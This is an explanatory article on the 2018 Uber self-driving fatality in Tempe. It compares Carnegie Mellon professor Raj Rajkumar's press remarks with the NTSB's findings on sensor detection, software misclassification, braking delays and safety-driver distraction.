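# Raj Rajkumar on the 2018 Uber self-driving fatality in Tempe

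## What happened in Tempe, and why was Rajkumar asked about it?

Ragunathan "Raj" Rajkumar is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and by 2018 he had worked on self-driving cars for more than a decade. On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber, the ride-hailing company, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. Within ten days, at least five news organisations had asked Rajkumar what might have gone wrong. He answered without access to the car's data. Federal investigators had the data and finished their work twenty months later, so readers can now compare his remarks with their findings.

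### The crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. It can recommend changes but not order them, and it does not assign legal fault. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, adopted on 19 November 2019, is the fullest account of the crash.

The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system (ADS), the sensors, computers and software that drive the car without human input. That Sunday evening it was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop that included downtown Tempe, and the ADS had been driving for about 19 minutes. The only person on board was the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if something went wrong. The car was heading north on Mill Avenue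 in the right-hand lane at 45 mph. Herzberg was walking east from the median across the northbound lanes, pushing the bicycle at her left side. The car hit her at 39 mph at 9:58 p.m. She died at the scene, and the safety driver was unhurt.

The car slowed from 45 to 39 mph because the ADS had planned a right turn at the next junction, not because of Herzberg. The NTSB later established that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that the safety driver had been looking down towards her phone.

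Herzberg crossed where there was no crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet to the north. Signs on the median prohibited crossing, although a decorative X of red brick there looked much like a footpath. Two left-turn lanes beside the two through lanes make the roadway 51 feet wide at that point, and she had crossed most of it when the car reached her. The road was dry, and six street lamps stood within about 600 feet, the closest 47 feet from the point of impact. Police found five of the six working when they arrived.

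Early press reports contained errors, including a wrong speed limit that people used in their arguments. Scientific American's *Uber Self-Driving Car Fatality Reveals the Technology's Blind Spots* reported that the car was traveling at 38 mph in a 35 mph zone. Claims Journal's *Uber's Deadly Robot Ride Foiled by Issue With Deciphering Detected Objects* (2018) put the posted limits in the area at 35 to 40 mph. In the same story, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies self-driving cars, asked why Uber was speeding. The NTSB gives the posted limit on that stretch as 45 mph, so the car was not speeding. Smith also said that a slower car can avoid some crashes that a faster one cannot, which is true whatever the limit was.

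The word "first" also needs qualifying, because a Tesla driver had died in May 2016 with the company's Autopilot switched on. Autopilot, however, assisted a human who was still supposed to be driving, while Uber had designed its system to do all the driving on a given route.

### How such a car works

Uber's ADS operated only on routes that the company had mapped in advance. On those routes it changed lanes, overtook slow vehicles, turned, and stopped at lights and stop signs. It sensed its surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light, radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, and cameras. Uber's Volvos each carried one lidar, ten radars and seven cameras, according to company figures reported by Reuters in *Uber’s use of fewer safety sensors prompts questions after Arizona crash* (Somerville, Lienert and Sage, 2018). The lidar was on the roof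 and scanned a full circle around the car. Lidar and radar work at night because they send out their own signals, but cameras need light from another source.

The software then uses those measurements to drive the car. It first detects that some object is present, then classifies it as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian, or "other" if nothing fits. From the label and the object's movement so far, it estimates where the object will go next, which engineers call path prediction. If the predicted path crosses the car's own, the system plans a way around the object or a stop, and the car steers or brakes. The cycle repeats continuously as new measurements come in.

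In the story that Claims Journal carried, Matthew Johnson-Roberson, a University of Michigan engineering professor who worked with Ford on self-driving cars, described the real challenge as telling people from cars, bushes and paper bags. The software uses this classification to predict how each object will move. A bush stays where it is, a cyclist in a traffic lane will usually continue along it, and a person on foot may walk straight across. If the software mislabels an object, it can wrongly predict that the car's path will stay clear, and the car may then fail to brake even though every sensor is working.

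Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Scientific American that a vehicle will not react at all if its sensors detect nothing. A car can also fail to react to something its sensors have detected, and the two failures look the same to a bystander. In March 2018 outsiders could tell that the Uber had not braked for Herzberg, but they could not tell from that alone which failure had occurred.

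### The police chief's account and the video

Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, gave the first official explanation on 19 March. She told the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been difficult to avoid whether a computer or a human was driving, because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway". She said the safety driver had described the moment as "like a flash". *Deadly crash raises questions about Uber self-driving system* (Krisher and Billeaud, 2018) reports that Moir also told the Chronicle the car was unlikely to be found at fault.

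IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* describes Moir's view as cautious speculation based on video from the car. The public did not have that video for two days, so anyone a reporter asked for an opinion had to rely largely on the police account of a woman stepping suddenly off a median in the dark.

Police released the footage on Wednesday 21 March. The forward view shows Herzberg walking out of a dark area, not darting into traffic. The headlights reveal her only a second or two before the car hits her, which seems at first to support Moir's account, but Kopytoff (2018), in *Video of Fatal Self-Driving Car Accident Shows Pedestrian’s Final Moments*, pointed out that she appears to be in the middle of the road at the moment of impact. A second camera, facing the cabin, shows the safety driver looking down until just before the end.

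Experts who watched the video disagreed with Moir almost immediately. Smith told Krisher and Billeaud that Herzberg "did not come out of nowhere" and that lidar and radar should have detected her and classified her as human. An analyst at Navigant Research, a consultancy, told them that she was well within the range of both. This is a strong reply to Moir, because a dark video shows only what a camera could record, and lidar and radar work in the dark. By the following week, Somerville and colleagues had cited seven experts who agreed that a self-driving system should have seen Herzberg and braked. In June 2018, Moir's own department, the Tempe police, also concluded that the crash had been "entirely avoidable", though it blamed the safety driver and not the software.

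### Why reporters called Rajkumar

Uber expressed sympathy and said it was cooperating with the authorities, but it did not answer Krisher and Billeaud's specific questions about the video. A week later it declined to discuss its radar with Reuters. The NTSB had only just sent a team to Tempe. To find out how a car with lidar and radar could hit someone on an open road, a reporter needed an engineer who had built such a car and did not work for Uber.

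Rajkumar was a suitable expert to ask. Scientific American said he had helped lead Carnegie Mellon's work on autonomous vehicles, including "Boss", the sport utility vehicle that won the 2007 Urban Challenge. DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised that contest for driverless vehicles in simulated city traffic. *Uber self-driving crash calls safety, rules into question*, an Associated Press story (Daniels and Christie, 2018), described him as the head of the university's autonomous vehicle programme, and Reuters described him as the head of the university's transportation center.

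Rajkumar also led Ottomatika, a company that made software for self-driving vehicles. It spun off from Carnegie Mellon in 2013. Delphi, a car-parts maker, invested in it in November 2014 and bought it in August 2015, according to the university's announcement, *Carnegie Mellon Spinoff Ottomatika Acquired by Delphi* (Stokes and Walters, 2015). Ottomatika's software had driven an Audi across the United States that year. Rajkumar told Conti (2015), in *Delphi buys CMU spinoff that makes self-driving car software*, that the financial terms were confidential. Carnegie Mellon University (2016) wrote that he had handed the company over and that his team's software was central to Delphi's own driving system.

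Delphi, which had bought Rajkumar's company Ottomatika, took the name Aptiv in December 2017 and was testing self-driving cars in Las Vegas when Herzberg died. The terms of the sale were secret, so it is unclear whether Rajkumar still had any financial interest in Aptiv's success. Scientific American, the Associated Press and Reuters did not mention Ottomatika. The story in Claims Journal came closest, with a passing reference to companies he works with.

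Rajkumar's university, Carnegie Mellon, had complicated ties to Uber. In February 2015 it announced a "strategic partnership" in which Uber would set up an Advanced Technologies Center near the campus and work with faculty and students on mapping, vehicle safety and autonomy (Carnegie Mellon University, 2015). Uber then hired away four of the university's faculty and 36 of its researchers and technicians. In September it gave the university $5.5 million for a new chair in robotics and three fellowships. *Here's why Uber just gave $5.5M to Carnegie Mellon* (Kokalitcheva, 2015) contrasted the gift with the departures, with some irony. Fortune's *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016) reported that the two had not worked together on any project by March 2016. The Pittsburgh operation grew into Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, whose car hit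 Herzberg.

Rajkumar stayed at the university, where Uber funded a robotics chair in a different department from his. Readers could suspect him of favoring Uber because it had donated to his employer, or of opposing it because Delphi, which bought his company, was a competitor. The interviews don't show whether either tie influenced him.

### The five interviews

Five interviews with Rajkumar about the crash have come to light. In order, with the USA Today interview placed only roughly:

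- Scientific American: between 19 and 21 March 2018, apparently before the video.
- Bloomberg, in a reprint by Claims Journal: published by 21 March, apparently before the video.
- USA Today: between 19 and about 26 March, with no way to tell whether before or after the video.
- Associated Press, by Daniels and Christie: published on 23 March, after the video.
- Reuters, by Somerville and colleagues: published on 27 March, after the video.

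The first three dates involve some inference. The Scientific American article is undated, but it includes a quote from a statement Uber issued on 19 March and has nothing about the video. Claims Journal ran its story, which also has nothing about the video, on 21 March without a byline; the story probably came from Bloomberg. The USA Today interview is available only second-hand, through Aupperlee's *Uber's former self-driving chief still believes in dream of safer roads*, a Pittsburgh newspaper story from on or just after Monday 26 March. The Reuters date comes from Insurance Journal's *Uber Cut Back on Safety Sensors on Volvo Involved in Fatal Accidents* (2018), a copy that appeared a day before the bylined version.

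The sources also vary a lot in how much they quote Rajkumar directly. Scientific American and the presumed Bloomberg story quote him several times. Daniels and Christie quote one sentence and paraphrase the rest. Somerville and colleagues also quote one sentence, and they attribute their other point jointly to him and former Uber employees, so it is hard to tell how much of the phrasing was his. Aupperlee relays one short quotation and a line of paraphrase from USA Today.

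## Did the sensors fail, or the software? Rajkumar's diagnosis and the investigators' findings

Radar and lidar both detected Elaine Herzberg more than five seconds before the car hit her. Uber's software then misclassified her, repeatedly discarded her past positions, and delayed braking after it finally predicted a collision. Rajkumar pointed to the misclassification within three days of the crash. Over the following week he also suggested the sensors, the processing hardware and a blind spot as possible explanations, but the federal record contains little support for these.

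### What Rajkumar said

Scientific American paraphrased Rajkumar as saying that the cameras might have missed the pedestrian at 10 p.m., but that darkness should not have affected the lidar or radar. Even when someone jaywalks, he told the magazine, "the vehicle is still always looking for obstacles in its path". He found the failure puzzling and offered no cause.

Rajkumar offered a diagnosis in an interview that Claims Journal ran and that Vision Systems Design's *Software reportedly at fault in Uber’s fatal self-driving accident* credits to Bloomberg. He said lidar works better at night because the glare of sunshine can interfere with it, so it would certainly have detected an obstacle. He thought any shortcoming was probably in the classification software, which had to deal with "an interesting combination of bicycle, bags and a pedestrian". He pictured the pedestrian standing still on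 the median. If the software had classified the obstacle correctly, he thought, the car "would have at least slammed on the brakes".

After police released the video, Rajkumar was less specific about what had failed. *More questions about that deadly Uber crash in Arizona* (2018), a post on the political blog Hot Air, quotes his USA Today interview at greater length than Aupperlee does and says it was published on 23 March, two days after the video came out. Rajkumar told the newspaper that lidar should have detected Herzberg well before impact, and that radar should have detected her throughout because she was moving. He said the fault might lie in the sensors, the hardware that processes their data, or the software, but did not choose between them.

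Rajkumar's comments in the Associated Press story of the same day come closest to blaming the sensors. Daniels and Christie paraphrase him as saying that Herzberg appeared to have been moving in the roadway for several seconds and that her presence still "wasn't sensed". That wording is theirs and may be looser or stricter than what he told them. He also said that lidar can have a blind spot.

Reuters' *After fatal crash, Uber's use of fewer safety sensors prompts questions* (2018), another printing of the story by Somerville and colleagues, reported that Uber had gone from seven lidars on its older Ford Fusion test cars to one on the Volvo's roof. Former employees and Rajkumar said that this left a blind spot around the car where the lidar could not fully detect pedestrians. In his only direct quotation, Rajkumar said, "Radar is supposed to compensate for (the lidar's) blind spot".

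In an email that the columnist Vivek Wadhwa quoted in Maine's Press Herald in late March, he also complained of a "serious mismatch" between Uber's choice of sensors and the conditions in which it used them. For example, he thought the cameras added nothing in the dark. He listed Uber's "software capabilities" among the problems too.

Rajkumar did not give a single diagnosis in these remarks. Before the video, he was sure that the lidar had detected something and suspected the classifier. Afterwards, he allowed that the sensors might not have worked. The video gave him some reason to hesitate, since a woman who had been crossing open lanes for several seconds should have been an easier case than a figure standing on a median. The reporters' questions also affected his answers, because Reuters was writing a story about missing lidars and would naturally ask about lidar.

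Other experts were also guessing. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher writing in IEEE Spectrum that March, set out three possibilities: the lidar never detected her, the software mistook her for something harmless, or it classified her correctly but mispredicted her movements. He wrote that most experts seemed to suspect misclassification, because a person pushing a bicycle with bags makes an unfamiliar shape in lidar data. Richard Murray, an engineering professor at the California Institute of Technology who had led its student self-driving team, told Reuters that a software failure was possible but "would be quite surprising since there was nothing else on the road".

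### What the car recorded

The first public answer came in early May 2018, when Meyer's *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona* (2018) relayed a report by the technology publication The Information that Uber now blamed the software its cars used to decide whether to avoid an object. On 24 May, the NTSB's preliminary report confirmed that the sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018).

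In their final report, NTSB investigators used data recorded by the ADS to reconstruct each change in the label it gave Herzberg and the path it predicted for her. The first label came from radar and all the later ones from lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
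| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its typical goal and its tracking history (the places where the sensors had already located it). For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was generally to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was already directly in the car's way.

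The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed. Two or three seconds of past positions would have shown that Herzberg was walking from left to right across the lanes. But she never kept one label for much more than a second, so the software repeatedly treated her as a new object. It also lost her speed for the same reason. Radar had estimated her speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but when lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software had no history for her and could not determine a speed.

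Lost history may not be the whole explanation. The software kept the bicycle label from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. At 3.5 feet per second, the walking speed that IEEE Spectrum says engineers use to time "walk" signals, Herzberg would have moved nearly four feet sideways in that time. The software still predicted a path straight up the left lane, which suggests that it gave more weight to the goal it assigned to a bicycle than to a second of sideways movement.

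Rajkumar was right that classification failed, but less accurate about why. He blamed the odd combination of bicycle, bags and person, whereas the NTSB attributed the failure to where she crossed, because there was no crosswalk and Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers. Rajkumar had told Scientific American that the car would look for obstacles even in a jaywalking case. It did, but it had no good way of predicting what a jaywalker would do. Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on test runs, so the omission is hard to excuse as unforeseeable.

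A correct label might not have been enough unless the software kept it. The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not at a crosswalk. It could predict that an object would cross only from its measured movement, and only while the software continually classified it as a pedestrian.

Given this evidence, Murray's argument fails. On an empty road, software doesn't have to pick one object out of many, but Uber's software mishandled a single object with nothing around it. In his defence, nothing malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, because Uber had designed the system to discard the object's history and ignore stationary objects classed as "other".

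None of Rajkumar's published remarks mentions tracking history. Someone outside the company would have found it very hard to guess that a car could detect a woman for five seconds and repeatedly discard its data on which way she was walking.

### The sensors and the blind spot

Rajkumar's first remark, about the dark, is well supported. Herzberg was 350 feet (107 metres) from the car 5.6 seconds before impact, and roughly 99 metres away when the lidar detected her. The NTSB gives the lidar's range as "over 100 meters", so it detected her at night at about the limit of its stated range.

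The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. This self-report is not conclusive, but those detection distances support it, and Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier. This evidence rules out two of the three possibilities Rajkumar gave USA Today. It also means the Associated Press paraphrase that her presence "wasn't sensed" is wrong if read literally.

Rajkumar was mostly right about the cameras. Herzberg becomes visible in the recording from the driving system's forward camera only about two seconds before impact, long after radar and lidar had detected her. But he went too far when he wrote in his email that cameras add no value at night, since Uber's forward camera also recognised traffic lights and signs.

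Velodyne, which made the lidar, acknowledged to Reuters that a roof-mounted unit has a blind spot of roughly three metres around the vehicle. The laser beams cover only a narrow vertical range, so they pass over low objects close to the car. Former employees said that the tall Volvo made this worse. One of them described a test run in late 2016 in which a Volvo failed to detect a delivery truck's lowered tailgate lift and nearly hit it at 35 mph. Uber used fewer lidar units than its rivals Waymo, which had six on each car, and General Motors, which had five. According to a former employee, Uber's justification was that it "overdid it" with the Fusions.

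But the blind spot did not cause Herzberg's death. The lidar had detected her from some 99 metres away, and the software had already made every decision that mattered by the time she was within three. At 39 mph, or 17.4 metres per second, a car crosses three metres in about 0.17 seconds, so even a perfect view at that range would have come too late to help.

Rajkumar's point that radar should back up the lidar is sound, and radar detected the pedestrian first that night. The NTSB counted eight radars on the car, two fewer than Uber had told Reuters, and found that together they provided 360-degree coverage. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, notes that the car's near-range cameras and its twelve ultrasonic sensors, which have a range of five metres, were not in use at the time. Rajkumar's general worry about Uber's sensors therefore had some basis, although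 none of the NTSB's findings about the crash concerns the number of lidars.

Velodyne's president, Marta Hall, told Reuters that a car needs side lidars to avoid pedestrians, especially at night. In an email to Bloomberg that Aupperlee quotes, she wrote that the roof unit could clearly image Herzberg and her bicycle, but that it "doesn't make the decision to put on the brakes". Both statements suited a company that sold lidars and did not want the blame, but the NTSB's timeline supports the second one.

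### Would the car have "slammed on the brakes"?

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of an unknown stationary object. At 1.2 seconds, it relabelled the object a bicycle and predicted the bicycle would be squarely in the car's lane, and steering around it was no longer possible. Uber's system did not brake as hard as possible, as a human driver who noticed a bicycle there would.

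Uber limited its software's braking to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.7 g, and allowed it to increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision would exceed either limit, the software classed the situation as an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second, or until the safety driver took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber expected the driver to intervene, but no alert sounded when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it feared false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need.

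After that second, the car braked up to the limits if doing so could prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and started to slow gently, so it never braked hard merely to make an unavoidable impact less severe. In Tempe, the delay ended and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, with the car still doing about 40 mph. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* objects that the car could still have braked to reduce the force of the impact.

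The crash does not directly test Rajkumar's claim that such a car would have "slammed on the brakes", because the software never recognised a pedestrian. But the design is still evidence against the claim. The NTSB's examples of sudden hazards include a hidden pedestrian darting in front of the car, and its account does not exempt pedestrians from the one-second delay. If the software had first recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would apparently have behaved the same way.

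Stopping from 45 mph within both of Uber's limits takes about 42 metres, or a little over two seconds of travel at that speed. If the software had identified her and predicted her crossing before that point, the car could have stopped before the situation became an emergency, so action suppression would not have been triggered. Rajkumar was probably right that recognising her would have prevented the crash, provided it happened early enough, but the car would not have needed to slam on the brakes.

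Uber's simulation supports this. The company replayed the crash with software from September 2018, which classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, and avoided her. But Uber had also changed the software to retain tracking history and treat jaywalking as a possible goal for pedestrians, so the simulation doesn't establish how much a correct label alone would have helped.

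How much would hard braking have helped at 1.2 seconds? The car was doing about 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If full braking of 7 m/s² had begun instantly, the speed at impact, v, would have been given by:

v² = 19.2² − (2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 61

That makes v about 7.8 metres per second, or just under 18 mph, instead of the actual 39 mph. The calculation is idealised because it leaves out the time brakes take to build up force.

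Todd Humphreys, who studies navigation at the University of Texas, estimated in UT Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph, which would have given Herzberg a better chance of surviving. His figure is higher mainly because he allowed only 1.3 seconds for braking, the time given in the preliminary report and revised to 1.2 in the final report. A braking car takes longer to cover the same distance, so it has more time to lose speed.

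Both estimates assume braking that Uber's software did not allow. The software capped the build-up of braking at 5 m/s³, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the car had. Under that cap, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph even without the one-second delay, called action suppression. The delay was a bad design, but removing it alone would not have lowered the impact speed much. Uber later removed it and raised the cap to 20 m/s³. With that cap, the same calculation gives an impact speed in the low 20s mph.

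Rajkumar did not anticipate any of this in his published remarks. Brad Templeton, who blogs about self-driving cars, anticipated only part of it. Soon after the crash, he listed four leading possible causes. In 4brad's *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver*, he counted two of them as correct: misclassification as a bicycle, and a system that called for a stop but could not apply the brakes. He had not suspected that Uber blocked hard stops on purpose.

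The factory Volvo fits Rajkumar's description better than Uber's system does. It came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's modified car disabled it whenever the ADS was driving. Bloomberg reported in May 2018 that Uber said it did this to reduce "erratic behavior". By the final report, Volvo and Uber had given the NTSB more technical reasons: the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands.

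Volvo simulated what its braking system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the 20 runs the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, and the system's pedestrian function was rated only up to 43 mph, just below the car's speed at that moment. Even so, the simulated result looks much better than that of Uber's system, which slowed the car gently in the last fifth of a second. Uber later changed its radar frequency, worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority, and kept Volvo's automatic braking enabled when it resumed road tests in December 2018.

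## What did he say about relying on a safety driver?

Rajkumar said that Uber's cars carried a safety driver because the technology was not mature enough to do without one. After the video came out, he said that safety drivers would always be distracted and that having only one in the car was a problem. The NTSB later reached much the same view, although it named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash.

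### What he said

Rajkumar's first comment predates the video. He told Scientific American that "the human has a very specific safety role to play". The magazine added, apparently still paraphrasing him, that the software could not handle many unexpected situations. A driver was most likely to take over when snow hid the lane markings, or downtown among weaving taxis and jaywalkers. At this stage he described the job's purpose but did not say whether people could do it reliably. The mention of jaywalkers was apt because Uber's software left the safety driver to handle much of that risk.

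After the video came out, Daniels and Christie paraphrased Rajkumar as saying that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, appeared distracted. The footage does not show what she was looking at. The public did not learn until June that, according to police, her account on the streaming service Hulu had been playing the television show *The Voice* for about 42 minutes before the crash (Sperling, 2018).

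He said the most about safety drivers in CityLab's *Former Uber Backup Driver* (2018), published in the last days of March. He said the lack of "a second set of eyes" was "a problem I can see". The reporter paraphrased his other comments. He said test cars would be more dangerous with nobody at the wheel, but that safety drivers, being people, will always be distracted. He suggested that Uber could install cameras to check in real time that drivers were watching the road. He also said that, by his calculations, Herzberg might have lived if the driver had seen her even half a second earlier.

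### Could an attentive driver have saved her?

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could probably have seen Herzberg in time to avoid hitting her. Four nights after the crash, Tempe police stood an officer in dark clothes beside the road with a bicycle, while another officer drove the same Volvo towards her. The driver could see her from 637 feet away. The test made her easier to spot, since the driver was going 5 mph and knew somebody would be there. But Herzberg was only 350 feet away when the radar first detected her, and nothing blocked Vasquez's view of her from then on.

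The investigators took into account that the car was still leaving a bend at that moment, when drivers tend to watch their own lane. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before impact, just as Herzberg entered the left through lane. Braking tests showed that the Volvo could slow at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. The NTSB concluded from this that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

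This estimate looks cautious. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds of braking from the time the car would have taken to reach Herzberg without braking. But a car that brakes to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered at a steady speed in the same time. At 0.92 g the Volvo would have needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph, and at the NTSB's deadline it was about 120 feet from Herzberg.

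Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated* puts a driver's average reaction time at about 2.3 seconds. A driver who noticed Herzberg on reaching the straight and took that long to react would have started braking about 95 feet away, which is still enough room to stop.

Rajkumar's claim about half a second is harder to support. Vasquez looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, so she needed about a second to react. If she had looked up half a second earlier and then braked as hard as the car could, she would have hit Herzberg at about 30 mph instead of 39. Herzberg might have survived that, which is all CityLab reports him claiming. Vasquez would have had to look up more than a second earlier to avoid hitting her by braking.

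Gary Marchant, a professor of law and emerging technologies at Arizona State University, told Scientific American that a safety driver has to take over before the car meets a situation it cannot handle. He said a last-minute takeover is unlikely to prevent a crash because most crashes happen suddenly.

Uber's emergency plan had this weakness, since it relied on Vasquez to step in at the last second and the car alerted her too late to help. But Herzberg was in view for several seconds, so the crash was not sudden for anyone watching the road. Marchant's objection is strong against using a human as a last-second backup, but weaker against a safety driver who watches the road throughout and brakes without waiting for the car.

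### Why Vasquez was not watching

NTSB investigators timed Vasquez's glances in the cabin video. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her longest downward glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same section of Mill Avenue during the previous lap. She last looked down about six seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg.

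The NTSB called this distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which is a decline in attention while supervising a machine that usually works. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. People are worse at catching failures when failures are rare, so a safety driver's job gets harder as the car fails less often.

Uber's cars had been getting better. CityLab cites internal figures from March 2017 that show an average of 0.67 miles between human interventions on one Tempe loop. A former safety driver who had worked on the loop where Herzberg died told CityLab that an hour or two could go by without a takeover. "You think, maybe I could take my eyes off the road," he said. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

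J. Christian Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who has tested automated cars since the 1990s, told CityLab that an early form of adaptive cruise control was safer in some ways because it was less capable. It could not detect stationary objects, so drivers had to watch for every car that stopped ahead.

Vision Systems Design quotes Missy Cummings, who directs Duke University's Humans and Autonomy Laboratory, as telling CNN that the safety driver's failure to pay attention was "to be expected". Levin (2018) reports in *Uber Crash Shows ‘Catastrophic Failure’ Of Self-Driving Technology, Experts Say* that she said complacent safety drivers would be "a problem for every company", because people who monitor automation tend to become bored and disengaged. The NTSB agreed that "humans are very poor at this task".

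Complacency doesn't fully explain what Vasquez did, though. Former safety drivers described 8- to 10-hour shifts that wore down their concentration, but she had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. The show was already streaming when the car entered the public road, and the NTSB described the 26.5-second look as deliberate. Dozens of uneventful trips may have convinced her that looking away was safe, as the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, suggested in a separate statement, but she was still breaking a rule that she knew.

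Her own account is different, though in every version she was not watching the road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but it recorded no input from her at the time. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

Other safety drivers also used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule. It fired nine and retrained the other nine, although it told CityLab that it had a zero-tolerance policy. Uber seldom looked for offenders, so the real number was probably higher. This supports Cummings, because so many violations point to a problem with the job rather than one bad hire.

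### From two people to one

When Vasquez began her training, Uber put two people in each test car, one behind the wheel and one in the passenger seat recording events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 Uber merged the two jobs. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2018), citing a New York Times report, wrote that Uber did this despite some employees' safety concerns.

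An Uber spokeswoman told CityLab that keeping the car safe had never been the passenger-seat operator's role. But Ryan Kelley, a former safety driver in Pittsburgh, said his co-workers in that seat also watched the sidewalks for people about to step out. Ian Bennett, another former safety driver, said in CityLab's *Self-Driving Uber Investigation Reveals Handoff Problem* (2018) that it was easy to become complacent without a second person.

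Kelley had a grievance because Uber had dismissed him, but the NTSB came to the same conclusion. A second person could spot a hazard and act on it, and also reminded the driver of the job at hand. Merging the two jobs gave the driver a new reason to look away from the road, because the driver now had to use the tablet too. Of Rajkumar's points about safety drivers, the one about a "second set of eyes" is the one the investigation supports most clearly. Nobody can know whether a colleague typing notes would have seen Herzberg in time, but Vasquez would surely have found it harder to watch television with someone beside her.

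His suggestion about cameras was also sound. Each Uber car already had a camera facing the driver, but it only recorded. Supervisors said they rarely reviewed the videos, and Uber said its spot-checks usually followed a report of a possible infraction. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's videos. She had a clean disciplinary record and had earned a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

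After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and installed cameras that sound a chime and send a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. A system like that should have caught the Tempe driver's 26.5-second look away, more than 20 minutes before Herzberg died.

The role Rajkumar described was a real one, because a person watching the road could have made up for the software's failure. But Uber gave it to one person working alone, at a task that people do badly, and hardly ever checked on her. John Leonard, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had gone further in 2017, calling the idea of a human as a reliable backup "a fallacy". The Tempe crash can't settle whether he was right, because Uber's arrangement was so poor that its failure reveals little about how two well-supervised people would do.

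### The probable cause and the criminal case

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the driving environment and the ADS, because her personal cell phone visually distracted her throughout the trip. It listed these contributing factors:

- **Uber's Advanced Technologies Group:** inadequate safety risk assessment procedures, ineffective oversight of vehicle operators, and a lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing their automation complacency. The NTSB traced all of these to the group's "inadequate safety culture".
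- **Herzberg:** crossing Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk while impaired. Tests had found methamphetamine in her blood.
- **The Arizona Department of Transportation:** insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

Visual Expert, a website on human factors (the study of how people perform with machines), calls these conclusions "highly surprising". The NTSB accepts that people are bad at monitoring automation, yet it puts the person who monitored it badly ahead of the company that relied on her. The objection has force, because Uber could have predicted inattention and was in a better position than Vasquez to design around it. In the NTSB's favour, she could probably have prevented the crash by doing what Uber had trained her to do, and watching a show is much worse than letting one's mind wander. Landsberg thought that Uber's managers had also been complacent when they dropped the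 second person because everything was going well.

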